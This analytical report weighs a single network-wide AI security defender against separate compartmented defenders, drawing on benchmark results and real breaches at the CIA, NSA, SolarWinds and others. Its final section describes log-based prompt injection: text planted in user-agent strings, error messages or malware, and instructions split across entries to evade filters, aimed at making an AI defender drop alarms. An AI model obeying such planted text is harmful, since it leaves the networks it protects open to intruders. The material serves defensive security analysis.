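Small differences in CAGE 4 scores mean very little. The official evaluation doesn't fix the random choices that defenders make, so the same software gets a different score each time. Rice and colleagues found that two evaluations of KEEP on the same 100 simulated networks could differ by 14.9 points, while first and second place in the competition were only 4.65 points apart. If sharing information improved scores by a dozen points, the improvement could easily fail to show up in a single comparison.

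The score also subtracts one point for each order to restore a machine, whether or not the order takes effect. The published penalty tables omit this deduction. It accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert in the audit, so most of the apparent difference in skill comes from how often they restore machines. A defender with a wider view might find more intruders, restore more machines and lose part of its advantage to the deduction. This happened to the all-seeing supervisor, whose gain for KEEP against the standard attacker was 12.5 points but would have been 37.5 without the deduction.

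The scores are reliable evidence that active defenders beat inactive ones by a wide margin and that results depend heavily on the attacker. KEEP lost about six times as much to the harsher attacker as to the standard one. Any claim that separate defenders are good enough should therefore specify the attacker. None of these attackers was designed to steal secrets quietly from several zones at once.

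### Training on everyone's records

Defenders can also share information while they learn and then work separately. In one common method, a second model called a critic scores each defender's decisions during training. The critic can use records from either that defender's zone or the whole network. Once training ends, each defender acts only on its own zone's records.

Singh and colleagues compared the two. The defenders with an all-seeing critic did better during training but worse in the final evaluation, against all four attackers:

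| Attacker | Critic sees one defender's zones | Critic sees the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −180 | −246 |
| Stealthy | −166 | −218 |
| Aggressive | −228 | −256 |
| Focused on critical services | −247 | −333 |

They suggest that the defenders, once limited to local information, couldn't make good use of what the critic had known. But training is unpredictable. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its own recipe, the results ranged from −190 to −317, so a gap of 66 points between two methods could be due to a lucky run.

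Wang and Dechene averaged 25 training runs for each method, which makes their result more dependable, though they used much shorter episodes and only the first phase of the mission. Critics that saw everything did better than critics that saw one defender's zones with the older of two learning methods, but about equally well with the newer one. Wang and Dechene suggest that sharing added little to the newer method because defenders in separate zones have few ways to affect one another.

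Researchers have studied a similar question by training intrusion detectors on recorded traffic. They can train one detector on every site's records, train a separate detector for each site, or use federated learning, in which sites share model updates but not logs. Pooling should help most when sites have recorded different attacks. If ten attack methods are divided evenly among five sites, a detector trained at one site can learn only two of them, while a pooled detector could learn all ten. If every site has recorded all ten, pooling mainly adds more examples of the same methods.

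Normal activity also differs between compartments, which can make a pooled detector worse. Suppose administrators in compartment A run backups every night, while those in compartment C never do. A detector trained on both may learn that backups are usually harmless and ignore one in C that should have raised an alarm. To avoid this, each record must be labeled with its compartment so that the detector can learn a separate baseline for each. A federated detector has the same problem, because A's updates push the shared model toward ignoring backups while C's push it toward flagging them.

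Detection rates alone can therefore mislead. Take a program that records a million events a day, ten of which belong to an intruder. A local detector that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest produces about 1,000 false alarms. A pooled detector that catches nine but flags 0.2 percent produces about 2,000. The pooled detector has the better detection rate, but the program may not have the staff to check twice as many alarms. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

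Published detection rates on standard datasets are also less reliable than they look. Rice and colleagues cite Flood and colleagues, who found design flaws in seven benchmark intrusion datasets, and Bilot and colleagues, who rebuilt eight detectors in a common framework and found that the published rankings did not hold. A difference of one or two percentage points between a pooled and a federated detector on such data would be weak evidence about the effect of compartments.

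### The State Department's mailbox logs

A defender may gain more from better records of its own segment than from anyone else's records. Singh and colleagues gave their defenders more information in steps, all of it from each defender's own zones. Remembering past alerts raised the score by 12 percent, signs of malicious files on their own machines raised it by a further 42 percent, and information from decoys added 11 percent. These tests used different settings from the test on messages, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the small benefit found there. They do suggest that a program should check what its local defenders are missing before it combines their logs.

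The 2023 theft of US government email shows the same thing on real networks. A Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge the digital tokens that let people into their mailboxes. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for organizations too. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts that investigated the theft.

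The State Department noticed the break-ins in mid-June, about a month after they began. It paid for a premium license that included a log of each time someone opened items in a mailbox, and its staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for unusual access in that log. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated it and reported it to Microsoft.

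Many of the other victims had no such log, because Microsoft didn't include it in cheaper licenses. In an advisory that July, CISA and the FBI wrote that they knew of no other audit logs that would have revealed the activity. Combining the ordinary logs of all 22 organizations would probably not have exposed the theft, no matter how capable the system searching them. Microsoft soon agreed to give more customers the mailbox log at no extra cost.

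Besides having the log, the State Department needed somebody to know what normal access looked like, write a rule and follow up an alarm that might have been false. An AI defender confined to the department's own records could have done all of that. The intruders' unusual way of reading mail made the theft detectable there, without evidence from a second organization.

Combined records from across the victims became valuable after the alarm. The State Department could see only its own mailboxes, while Microsoft ran the email service for all the victims. Once Microsoft knew what to look for, it searched across its customers and found the other 21 organizations. Without that search, some of them might never have learned that anyone had read their mail. Microsoft also worked out that the intruders were using its own key, which let it shut them out everywhere at once.

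But Microsoft had been able to look across its customers since the first break-in, and it noticed nothing until one of them called. Its wide view helped only after a local defender with a better log and a specific suspicion told it where to look. This somewhat supports a design in which separate defenders raise the alarm and a combined search starts only afterward. But it is only one case, and a better central defender might have spotted in May that a consumer key was opening government mailboxes.

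### How large the gap could be

The advantage of a network-wide defender probably depends most on how many intrusions cross boundaries between compartments. Suppose separate defenders stop half of all intrusions, and a network-wide defender also stops half of the remaining ones that cross a boundary but none of the others. The network-wide defender then stops 2.5 percentage points more intrusions if one in ten crosses a boundary, and 22.5 points more if nine in ten do.

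The earlier model assumes that attackers have a 10 percent chance of entering each compartment each year. With the smaller gap, a network-wide defender would be justified only if attackers captured it less than once in 400 years. With the larger gap, it would be justified even if they captured it up to about once in 44 years. Both figures somewhat understate the case for network-wide visibility, since an intrusion that crosses boundaries usually exposes more than one compartment.

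CAGE 4's standard attacker is close to the low end, and separate defenders handle it well. Zabarah and colleagues studied attacks on multiple institutions, which are closer to the high end, and their rule for joined records caught nearly all of them. Neither result comes from real spies in real compartments, and the share of such spies' intrusions that cross compartment boundaries is not public. That share should be higher in programs whose compartments share accounts, administrators and servers, as A, B and C did, and lower in programs that give each compartment its own.

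## What thefts at the CIA and the NSA show about compartments and monitoring

The main fear in classified programs is that someone will quietly copy secrets from a network only cleared people can use. This has happened several times, and redacted official reviews of three large cases are now public. In each case the thief had a valid account, so the reviews are better evidence about access and monitoring inside classified networks than about outside hackers.

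### The CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which runs the agency's cyber operations. WikiLeaks called the collection Vault 7. The theft was the largest data loss in the agency's history, according to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017).

The task force concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. It couldn't narrow the range because DevLAN, the development network that held the tools, had no user activity monitoring and no thorough audit of its servers.

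The CIA had certified and accredited DevLAN, and the network met every agency requirement at the time. But the agency asked less of "mission systems", which individual units ran for their own work, than of its main office network. The task force found several weaknesses on DevLAN:

- Most of the sensitive cyber weapons were not in compartments.
- Users shared administrator passwords.
- No effective controls covered removable drives.
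- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

The thief was Joshua Schulte, a software developer who had also temporarily administered one of the servers. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* summarizes the trial evidence. Managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a colleague. In April he gave himself administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on. The CIA noticed, warned him and took administrator rights away from the developers.

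But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on a server before he lost his rights, and the session still worked. On April 20, after his colleagues had left, he used it to restore his rights and copy the backups. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

The CIA had detected the first misuse, but its response was incomplete. A defender authorized to act only on DevLAN could have closed Schulte's open sessions when he lost his rights. A log store run by other staff could have kept copies of the records he deleted. Neither measure would have required a view of any other network.

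The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, more than ten months later. The task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the files to a foreign government and nobody had published them. It added that the theft of the vast majority of data on the CIA's mission systems might go unnoticed in the same way.

Schulte's lawyers argued in his defense that security was so weak that hundreds of employees or contractors might have had access to the same information, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*.

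One part of DevLAN, the "Gold folder", was better protected. It held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The CIA task force assessed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, although it had everything from two other parts of the network.

This is weak evidence that stricter limits inside a network work. Better protection was only one of the task force's three reasons. Another was that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools, although Gold contained newer ones that were easier to exploit. The third was that Gold held several terabytes, which made it harder to export, so it might have escaped theft even without the extra protection. The Department of Justice later said that Schulte took the unit's "entire" tool development archives, and its summary doesn't mention the Gold folder.

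The task force wanted the CIA to separate the people, tools and knowledge behind its cyber weapons and to enforce strict need-to-know. It also wanted more monitoring, and criticized the agency for being slow to extend it to mission systems. These recommendations are compatible as long as each separated part has its own monitoring. The public text doesn't settle who, if anyone, should be able to read the monitoring records from every part.

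### A contractor at the NSA

The NSA monitored its networks much more than the CIA monitored DevLAN, but Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a systems administrator in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents from them in 2012 and 2013. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes his methods, none of which required advanced computer skills.

Snowden began with two common download tools that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. When internal web pages had numbered addresses, he wrote a short script to collect them all. He then used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal network drives, and he persuaded several colleagues to give him their credentials to reach information he couldn't access from his own account.

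The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying didn't set them off because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most people's and asked him about it, but he gave an explanation that fit his job.

More logs of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because a defender would have needed to know which transfers Snowden's managers had assigned to him in order to distinguish his theft from his work.

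In the spring of 2013 Snowden took a job with another contractor that gave him access to more documents. His new desk didn't have the kind of workstation he had been using to get files out, which had a loophole the NSA apparently didn't know about. So after hours he drove 20 minutes back to his old building, though his new job gave him no reason to go there.

These visits are the closest match in the three cases to the three-building example. A defender that compared logins and door records from both buildings with a list of employees' current jobs could have flagged them. But an employee returning to an old desk is only a weak sign of theft on its own.

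The committee thought that simpler measures would have stopped the theft or greatly reduced it. It suggested automatically detecting malicious use of the download tools. Its other two suggestions, disabling removable drives for staff who didn't need them and requiring two people for each transfer to such a drive, don't depend on detection.

The committee's staff didn't interview Snowden, and they relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his co-workers. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) disputed the committee's review and pointed out that much of the review's explanation of how he took the files was still secret.

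The NSA's records were more useful after the theft than during it. Investigators could reconstruct many of Snowden's steps and estimate how many documents he had removed, which the CIA's task force couldn't do for Vault 7. But they couldn't tell which documents had reached foreign governments, so the Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million as a precaution.

### Counting the NSA's privileged users

In June 2013 the NSA started a program called Secure-the-Net, which grew to 40 initiatives. Two years later the agency told Congress it had completed 34 of them. Congress ordered an audit, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors examined seven initiatives they considered especially important for security.

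| Initiative | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Create tiers of administrator access | Effective |
| Count system administrators and remove unneeded access | Effective |
| Require two people in data centers and machine rooms | Partial, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites visited |
| Require two forms of authentication for administrators | Partial, with some high-risk users left out |
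| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of staff who may move data on removable drives | Not effective |

The NSA couldn't show that it had fewer privileged users because it didn't know how many it had started with. Officials said they had tracked these users in a manually updated spreadsheet that they no longer had. In the summer of 2013, the agency removed privileged access from some users and made them justify getting it back. This gave the agency its first usable count, but it reported that count as a reduction when it should have treated it as the starting point.

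Suppose an agency guesses that it has 1,000 privileged users, asks them all to reapply, and approves 700. It might report a cut of 300, but if there were only 700 to begin with, nothing has changed. (These numbers are invented because the real ones are still secret.) The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that some NSA users had lost access they didn't need, but the number of privileged users rose steadily after the new count.

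The same thing happened with the staff who were allowed to move data on removable drives. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. In January 2014 the agency told everyone who wanted this authority to apply again. It received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of how many people had held the authority before, so it declared the initiative complete. The number of authorized staff then grew throughout the following year.

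The NSA replied that it had acted urgently and that its progress was "a good news story". It also said that policy changes, including a shift from need-to-know toward "need to share", had transformed the way its systems needed to work. Sharing may have made it harder to cut privileged access, since someone has to connect and maintain the shared systems.

Keith Alexander, the director at the time, had promised a more drastic change in August 2013, when he said that the NSA was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent, according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013). Machines would take over much of their work. Snowden had been one of about 1,000 administrators, The Fiscal Times reported.

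Cutting the number of administrators reduces risk only if the remaining ones don't gain too much access. Suppose each administrator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing secrets in a given year. With a thousand administrators, there would be about one theft a decade, and with a hundred, about one a century. But if each of the hundred looks after ten times as many systems, each theft could expose ten times as much, and the average loss would stay the same. The software that replaces the other 900 also needs privileged access, and so do the people who control it. A network-wide AI defender involves the same tradeoff.

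A second audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), is mostly blacked out, but its recommendations suggest that gaps remained more than four years after Snowden's disclosures. The Inspector General told the NSA to identify every desktop computer on its network, work out how to monitor devices without user activity monitoring, and establish how many enclaves, or separately protected groups of devices, were connected. An AI defender can't protect a whole network if nobody has a complete list of what is on it.

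AFCEA reported that the NSA's inspector general later found at least defined policies and procedures in all nine of the agency's information security areas. That is an improvement in written policy, but it doesn't show how many privileged users the agency has now.

### An airman on the night shift

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. For this work, he had an account on JWICS, the intelligence agencies' shared network, and the account also let him read intelligence. The FBI believes he began posting secrets on the chat platform Discord as early as February 2022. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

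The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that many people in the unit misunderstood need-to-know and thought that a clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read anything they could find there. The unit also encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, an effort it called "know your why".

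Teixeira could keep a server running without knowing where a foreign army's troops were, unlike the staff in Feynman's Oak Ridge story, who needed the reasons behind the safety rules to apply them well. The inspector general concluded that the briefings gave his unit's staff more classified information than they needed and made it harder to question anyone's need to know.

People noticed Teixeira's behavior as many as four times:

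- In July or August 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence on JWICS.
- In September, a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked that he had.
- In October, he asked detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer some with information he shouldn't have had.
- In January 2023, after two orders to stop, he was reading intelligence again.

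His supervisors wrote memos about three of these incidents but didn't send them to the proper security officials. After the last one, the officials received only a much milder version of the concerns. The inspector general found that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew. A proper report from any of them might have shortened the leak by several months.

The unit's technical controls were weak too. Nobody monitored print jobs, and members of the three-person night crew could be alone for hours. Their main duties were to watch the heating and cooling system and answer the phones. Teixeira could print documents and take them home to photograph.

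The Air Force already had an office for combining warning signs from computer monitoring, personnel files, medical staff and counterintelligence. The concerns in Teixeira's unit should have reached that office, but they stopped with his supervisors. Investigators had also found negative information during his background check, but nobody passed it on to his unit. The CIA task force described similar gaps between the agency's medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices.

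In both cases, officials had failed to combine what different offices knew about a person. Joining the logs of several compartments wouldn't have fixed that. An agency could also give an AI defender personnel and medical files, but a foreign intelligence service that captured the defender could then use those files to work out whom to recruit.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people and gave the unit's mission to other organizations. It also tightened need-to-know access to electronic and paper documents, according to its *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*.

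### How access limits help monitoring

All three men had more access than their work required, and nobody was monitoring them well enough to stop them. Fixing only one of these problems might not have prevented the thefts. If the CIA had put its tools into compartments but backed them all up to one server, Schulte could still have copied everything from there. If the agency had monitored DevLAN without dividing it, a developer opening any of the tools would have looked normal.

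Access limits also make theft easier to spot because they force a thief to act in unusual ways. Schulte's first offense stood out because he was no longer supposed to control that project. Snowden had to borrow credentials and change jobs to reach more documents. Teixeira, by contrast, could read a great deal on JWICS without doing anything technically unusual, and the people who caught him were mostly in the same room as him.

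A defender can use these limits without reading any secrets, because it needs to know only who may open which records and who opened them. Lists of who belongs to which compartment are also sensitive, as the example of the six engineers showed, but a defender inside one compartment needs just that compartment's list.

These cases are therefore a stronger argument for better monitoring within each network than for one defender that sees everything. Apart from Snowden's trips to his old building, most of the warning signs were available locally.

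### Outside hackers and AI defenders

A hacker who steals an administrator's password can reach whatever that administrator can, so the lessons about excessive access apply to hackers too. Snowden used other people's credentials, which can look much like an outside intrusion in the logs.

An insider can carry data out by hand, as Teixeira did when he took paper home, but a remote intruder usually has to send it over a network. At 100 megabits a second, sending the data taken in the Vault 7 theft would take four hours by the lower estimate of its size and about a month by the upper one. Limits on outgoing traffic could therefore be more effective against a remote intruder than against an employee with a drive in a pocket.

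Remote intruders also have no colleagues to notice their sticky notes or ask why they are at work so late. At the NSA and in Teixeira's unit, people became suspicious before any software flagged a problem, so automated monitoring probably matters more against outsiders than these cases suggest.

The three cases are also a biased sample, because all of them involved secrets that became public. A spy who passes documents to a foreign government tries to hide the theft. Agencies also have little reason to announce thefts that compartments or monitoring prevented. It is therefore impossible to estimate from these cases how often either control works.

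The thefts show even less about how well an AI defender would perform, since the reviews don't describe one on any of these networks. An AI defender might have flagged Snowden's copying, but it might also have flagged many honest administrators who copied files as part of their jobs. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of 1,000 administrators each month, the NSA would have had about 120 false cases a year to investigate. Snowden had an innocent explanation for the colleague who asked about his copying, and investigators with 120 cases to clear might have accepted it too.

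## When the monitoring system was the way in

Better monitoring might have stopped the thefts at the CIA and the NSA, but attackers have also entered networks through monitoring software. The case for a network-wide AI defender depends partly on how often that happens. In the earlier model of fifty compartments, such a defender was worth having only if attackers captured it in fewer than 3 percent of years.

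The best-documented cases involve ordinary monitoring software, a security scanner and commercial AI services, not AI defenders inside compartments. They are still relevant because each of those systems had access to places its owners had otherwise kept separate.

### SolarWinds

Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds, shows administrators all of a network's devices and applications in one place. Pearce, in *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, calls this "single pane of glass" monitoring. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that federal agencies used Orion to monitor network activity and manage network devices. To do this, Orion needed accounts on the systems it monitored. According to CISA, as reported in CRN's *Feds*, administrators commonly gave Orion pervasive privileges to give it enough visibility.

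Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service used Orion to reach SolarWinds' customers in several steps:

1. It broke into SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019.
2. It added a backdoor to a component of Orion before SolarWinds signed the software, so the altered file carried the company's genuine digital signature.
3. From March 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent the altered file to customers as a normal update.
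4. On each customer's network, the backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks and then contacted outside servers using ordinary web traffic, as Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, describe.
5. The attackers chose which customers to spy on and went further into those networks.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the altered update, but according to GAO, the attackers pursued only a small group of valuable ones. US agencies said in an early joint statement, quoted in Security Magazine, that this group included fewer than ten federal agencies so far. The attackers' choices therefore limited the damage more than any security control did. Working inside a network takes skilled people, and each extra victim raises the risk of discovery.

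The security company FireEye was one of the victims. In November 2020 its staff noticed that an employee's account had two phones registered for logging in. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, later told *60 Minutes* that they called the employee, who had registered only one of them. Investigators traced the intrusion to Orion. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the campaign public on December 13, about nine months after the first altered updates went out.

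SolarWinds customers ran their own copies of Orion, and an agency's copy didn't give it a view of every other agency's network, so the attack is a weaker argument against letting one system see everything than it seems. The copies were all vulnerable because they came from the same supplier, and separate defenders from one company would share that weakness. Using several suppliers would reduce that risk, but the program would have to vet each of them.

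### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security product Falcon disabled millions of computers, with no attacker involved. Falcon records what happens on a machine and can act to stop an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can observe and block other programs, but an error can crash the whole machine.

The update contained new rules for recognizing attacks. One rule checked a 21st value when the software supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights.

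CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which spared machines that were switched off or offline at the time. But many of the others crashed at every startup before they could download a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. The Army wants an undo function for IRON, its planned system for automatic responses, but a machine that crashes at startup can't receive an undo command.

The update crashed machines but didn't expose any secrets, so it shows the danger of giving a defender power over machines rather than of letting it read their data. A central AI defender that only received copies of logs couldn't have crashed the machines that sent them.

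It can be hard, though, to give a defender read access without also giving it some power to do harm. The faulty rules only specified what Falcon should look for. Any log collector that runs in the kernel can disable a machine by mistake, even if the program never gave it response authority. A program can keep collectors out of the kernel, but they will then collect less data. It can also install each update in one compartment a day before installing it in the others, which works equally well with one defender or fifty.

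### Keys held by scanners and AI services

In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, which CyberScoop describes as an AI chat agent for sales. Businesses had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce, and each token let its holder into those records without a password. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and cloud keys.

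They report no changes to customers' records. The attackers deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but the logs survived. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens on August 20, twelve days after the earliest known theft. Some of the stolen tokens also opened Google email accounts, but only those that customers had connected to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same company. This is a small piece of evidence for partial visibility, since that limit held even after the attackers had the tokens.

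A compromised security scanner caused wider damage in March 2026. Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws. Many organizations run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their software. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy's publishing system in late February. Trivy's developers replaced their credentials on March 1 but missed some, which the attackers used on March 19 to publish altered versions of Trivy. The altered versions first copied any passwords and keys they could find and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

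One victim was the European Commission, which received an altered version of the scanner through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, believes the attackers used the scanner to get a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. They used the key to create another one and to copy data belonging to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, including at least 29 other EU bodies. The original key also had management rights over other Commission accounts. The Commission disabled it on March 25, and investigators had found no sign that the attackers used it to move into those accounts. The attackers didn't alter any websites, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.

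Trivy only needed to read software and report flaws, but it could expose the Commission's cloud key because it ran where that key was available. An AI defender that reads code would create the same risk unless it worked on a copy of the code, on a machine with no keys.

A case from October 2026 shows how read access can turn into the power to change things. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, summarizes what three of its customers reported:

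- Uber said that the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data. Its alerts never fired.
- Notion said that the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI. They came from fewer than 1 percent of its workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.
- Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, said that a key it had given Fireworks opened a store of records of what coding agents had done. Some of those records contained credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

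Cursor's records were a kind of telemetry. A central log store could give an attacker the same opportunity, because passwords often end up in logs when people type them into commands or programs print them in error messages. Each compartment would have to remove credentials from its logs before sending them, and would probably miss a few.

Two other companies had similar losses in 2026. Anodot's AI software looks for anomalies in business data, which is somewhat like an AI defender's work. Attackers stole Anodot's tokens and used them mainly to take data that customers kept with the cloud company Snowflake, according to RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers via Anodot Third-Party SaaS Integration* (2026). Snowflake said that the theft affected a small number of its customers and that nobody had breached its own systems.

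In October, attackers used one credential from ConnectWise's backup service to sign in to the Microsoft 365 accounts of 173 organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026). Zorz reported in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) that ConnectWise had suspended the service.

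### What isolation would have prevented

Many classified networks have no connection to the internet, so the tokens stolen from Drift, Anodot and ConnectWise would have been useless against them. But these networks still need software from outside, and someone has to carry in the updates. Administrators can wait to see whether an update causes trouble elsewhere before installing it.

| Bad update | Time until withdrawal or exposure | Would a week's wait have avoided it? | Effect on an isolated network |
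|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, 2020 | About nine months | No | Backdoor present but cut off from the attackers |
| Falcon, 2024 | 78 minutes | Yes | Machines crash once someone installs it |
| Trivy, March 19, 2026 | About 12 hours | Yes | Scanner collects keys but can't send them out |

Isolation therefore protects secrets better than it protects machines. Malicious software that needs no further instructions can still do damage on an isolated network, as Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges. An attacker could also design an update that hides what it collects in files that staff later take off the network.

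Aqua Security's commercial version of Trivy escaped the attack partly because the company, which builds it separately, adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review. But delaying updates also leaves known flaws unfixed, and agencies expect a surge of urgent patches. Waiting nine months for every update to avoid another compromise like Orion's would probably do more harm than good.

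### Why these cases don't give a yearly probability

We can't tell from these cases how often attackers capture a system like Orion in a given year.

The count of captures is incomplete. In a passage quoted by the House Oversight Democrats (2022), GAO warned that the attackers might still have undiscovered access to networks they entered through Orion. Six agencies told GAO they couldn't generate and keep enough telemetry to work out what had happened on their networks. Even for a well-known campaign, estimates can vary widely. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the security company Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 online business systems affected by the series of attacks that included the one on Trivy. By August, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, two other firms had counted more than 2,500 organizations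 whose credentials attackers had stolen through just one of the products that used the poisoned scanner.

The number of systems that attackers could have captured is also uncertain, and there is no agreed list of which products to count. Two captures in ten years would be a rate of 1 percent per product per year if 20 products had comparable access, but 0.04 percent if 500 did. Some of the thresholds in the earlier model fall between these two rates.

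Counting customers instead of products doesn't solve the problem. If 100 of the 18,000 Orion customers had suffered further intrusions, the average risk would have been about 1 in 180. That average would understate the risk to a classified weapons program, because the attackers chose victims for their value and such a program would have been among the most valuable. The customers' experiences also weren't independent. One altered update reached them all, so they are closer to a single trial than to 18,000.

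A long record without captures would be better evidence. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of capture is below 3 percent, a program would need about 100 years of independent use without a capture, such as ten unrelated systems running for ten years each. It would also need to be confident that it would have noticed a capture. AI defenders are too new to have such a record, and attackers may have another way to take control of them, by planting text in logs.

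These cases show that capture is a plausible risk. Foreign intelligence services and criminals have both captured monitoring systems, and the criminals did so at several companies within about a year. Anyone who proposes a network-wide defender with a capture rate well below 3 percent should explain why it would be much harder to capture than these systems were.

### The tools that found the intruders

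Supporters of network-wide visibility can reply that monitoring also exposed some of these attacks. The European Commission's security center received alerts about unusual use of its cloud account and a jump in network traffic. The alerts came five days after the attackers got the key, too late to save the data, but they let the Commission cut off the attackers, who are not known to have gone further. Without any monitoring, the Commission might first have learned of the theft when criminals published the data on March 28.

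Attackers and defenders can use the same software. At the Commission, the attackers ran TruffleHog, a free program that searches for exposed passwords and keys. After the Drift thefts, Larsen and colleagues advised victims to run it too, so they could find and replace exposed keys.

Judging such tools fairly would require comparing the thefts they cause with those they prevent, but prevented thefts rarely become public. Weak monitoring causes problems too. The six agencies that lacked telemetry couldn't properly investigate what had happened on their networks.

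The tool that detects an intrusion also needs to be separate from the one the attackers have compromised. FireEye's first clue came from its login records, and the Commission's alerts came from its own security center, not from Trivy. When the SolarWinds campaign became public, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, so they lost one of their main ways to monitor their networks as they began searching for Russian intruders. A program that relied on one AI defender would have the same problem if it had to disconnect that defender. It could prepare by keeping a second log store from another supplier, with different administrators, even if that store held only logins and changes to permissions.

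## Whether an AI defender can be misled by what it reads, or exceed its task

An attacker who can't reach an AI defender through its supplier or a stolen key may still be able to influence it by planting text in the records it reads. A defender could also do harm without an attacker if it pursued its task in ways its operators hadn't approved. Researchers have tested the first risk in several experiments on models that manage computer systems and networks or examine security records. Evidence on the second risk comes largely from incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

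### How intruders get text into logs

When someone visits a website, their browser sends its name and version, which the server usually logs. Visitors can replace that name with any text. They also choose the address they request and the username they type into a login form. An intruder already inside a network can choose the names of files and scheduled tasks. The log entry that records an attack can therefore carry the attacker's message to the defender, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

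Error messages are especially useful to attackers because programs typically log the input that caused a failure, so that engineers can find the fault. Any user who can cause an error can therefore put text in the log without special access, as Shah (2026) notes in *LogJack*. According to Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON, such text could make a defender drop a real alarm, investigate a decoy, or turn its own tools against the network.

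An isolated compartment has no public website, so outsiders can't write to its logs this way. The text would have to come from an intruder who already has access, a disloyal employee, or a file that staff carried in. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia, Nakajima describes a malicious program that contained instructions for any AI analyzing it to report that it had found no malware.

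Wider read access gives text planted by an intruder more influence. If each of 50 compartments has its own defender, text planted in one compartment's logs can mislead only that compartment's defender. If one defender reads the logs of all 50, an intruder who can write to the least protected compartment's logs might influence the defense of the other 49.

An intruder could also split an instruction across several compartments. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) split instructions among several log entries to get past filters that check one entry at a time. These attacks succeeded 76.4 percent of the time, because the models read the entries together. A defender that reads across compartments might combine the pieces in the same way.

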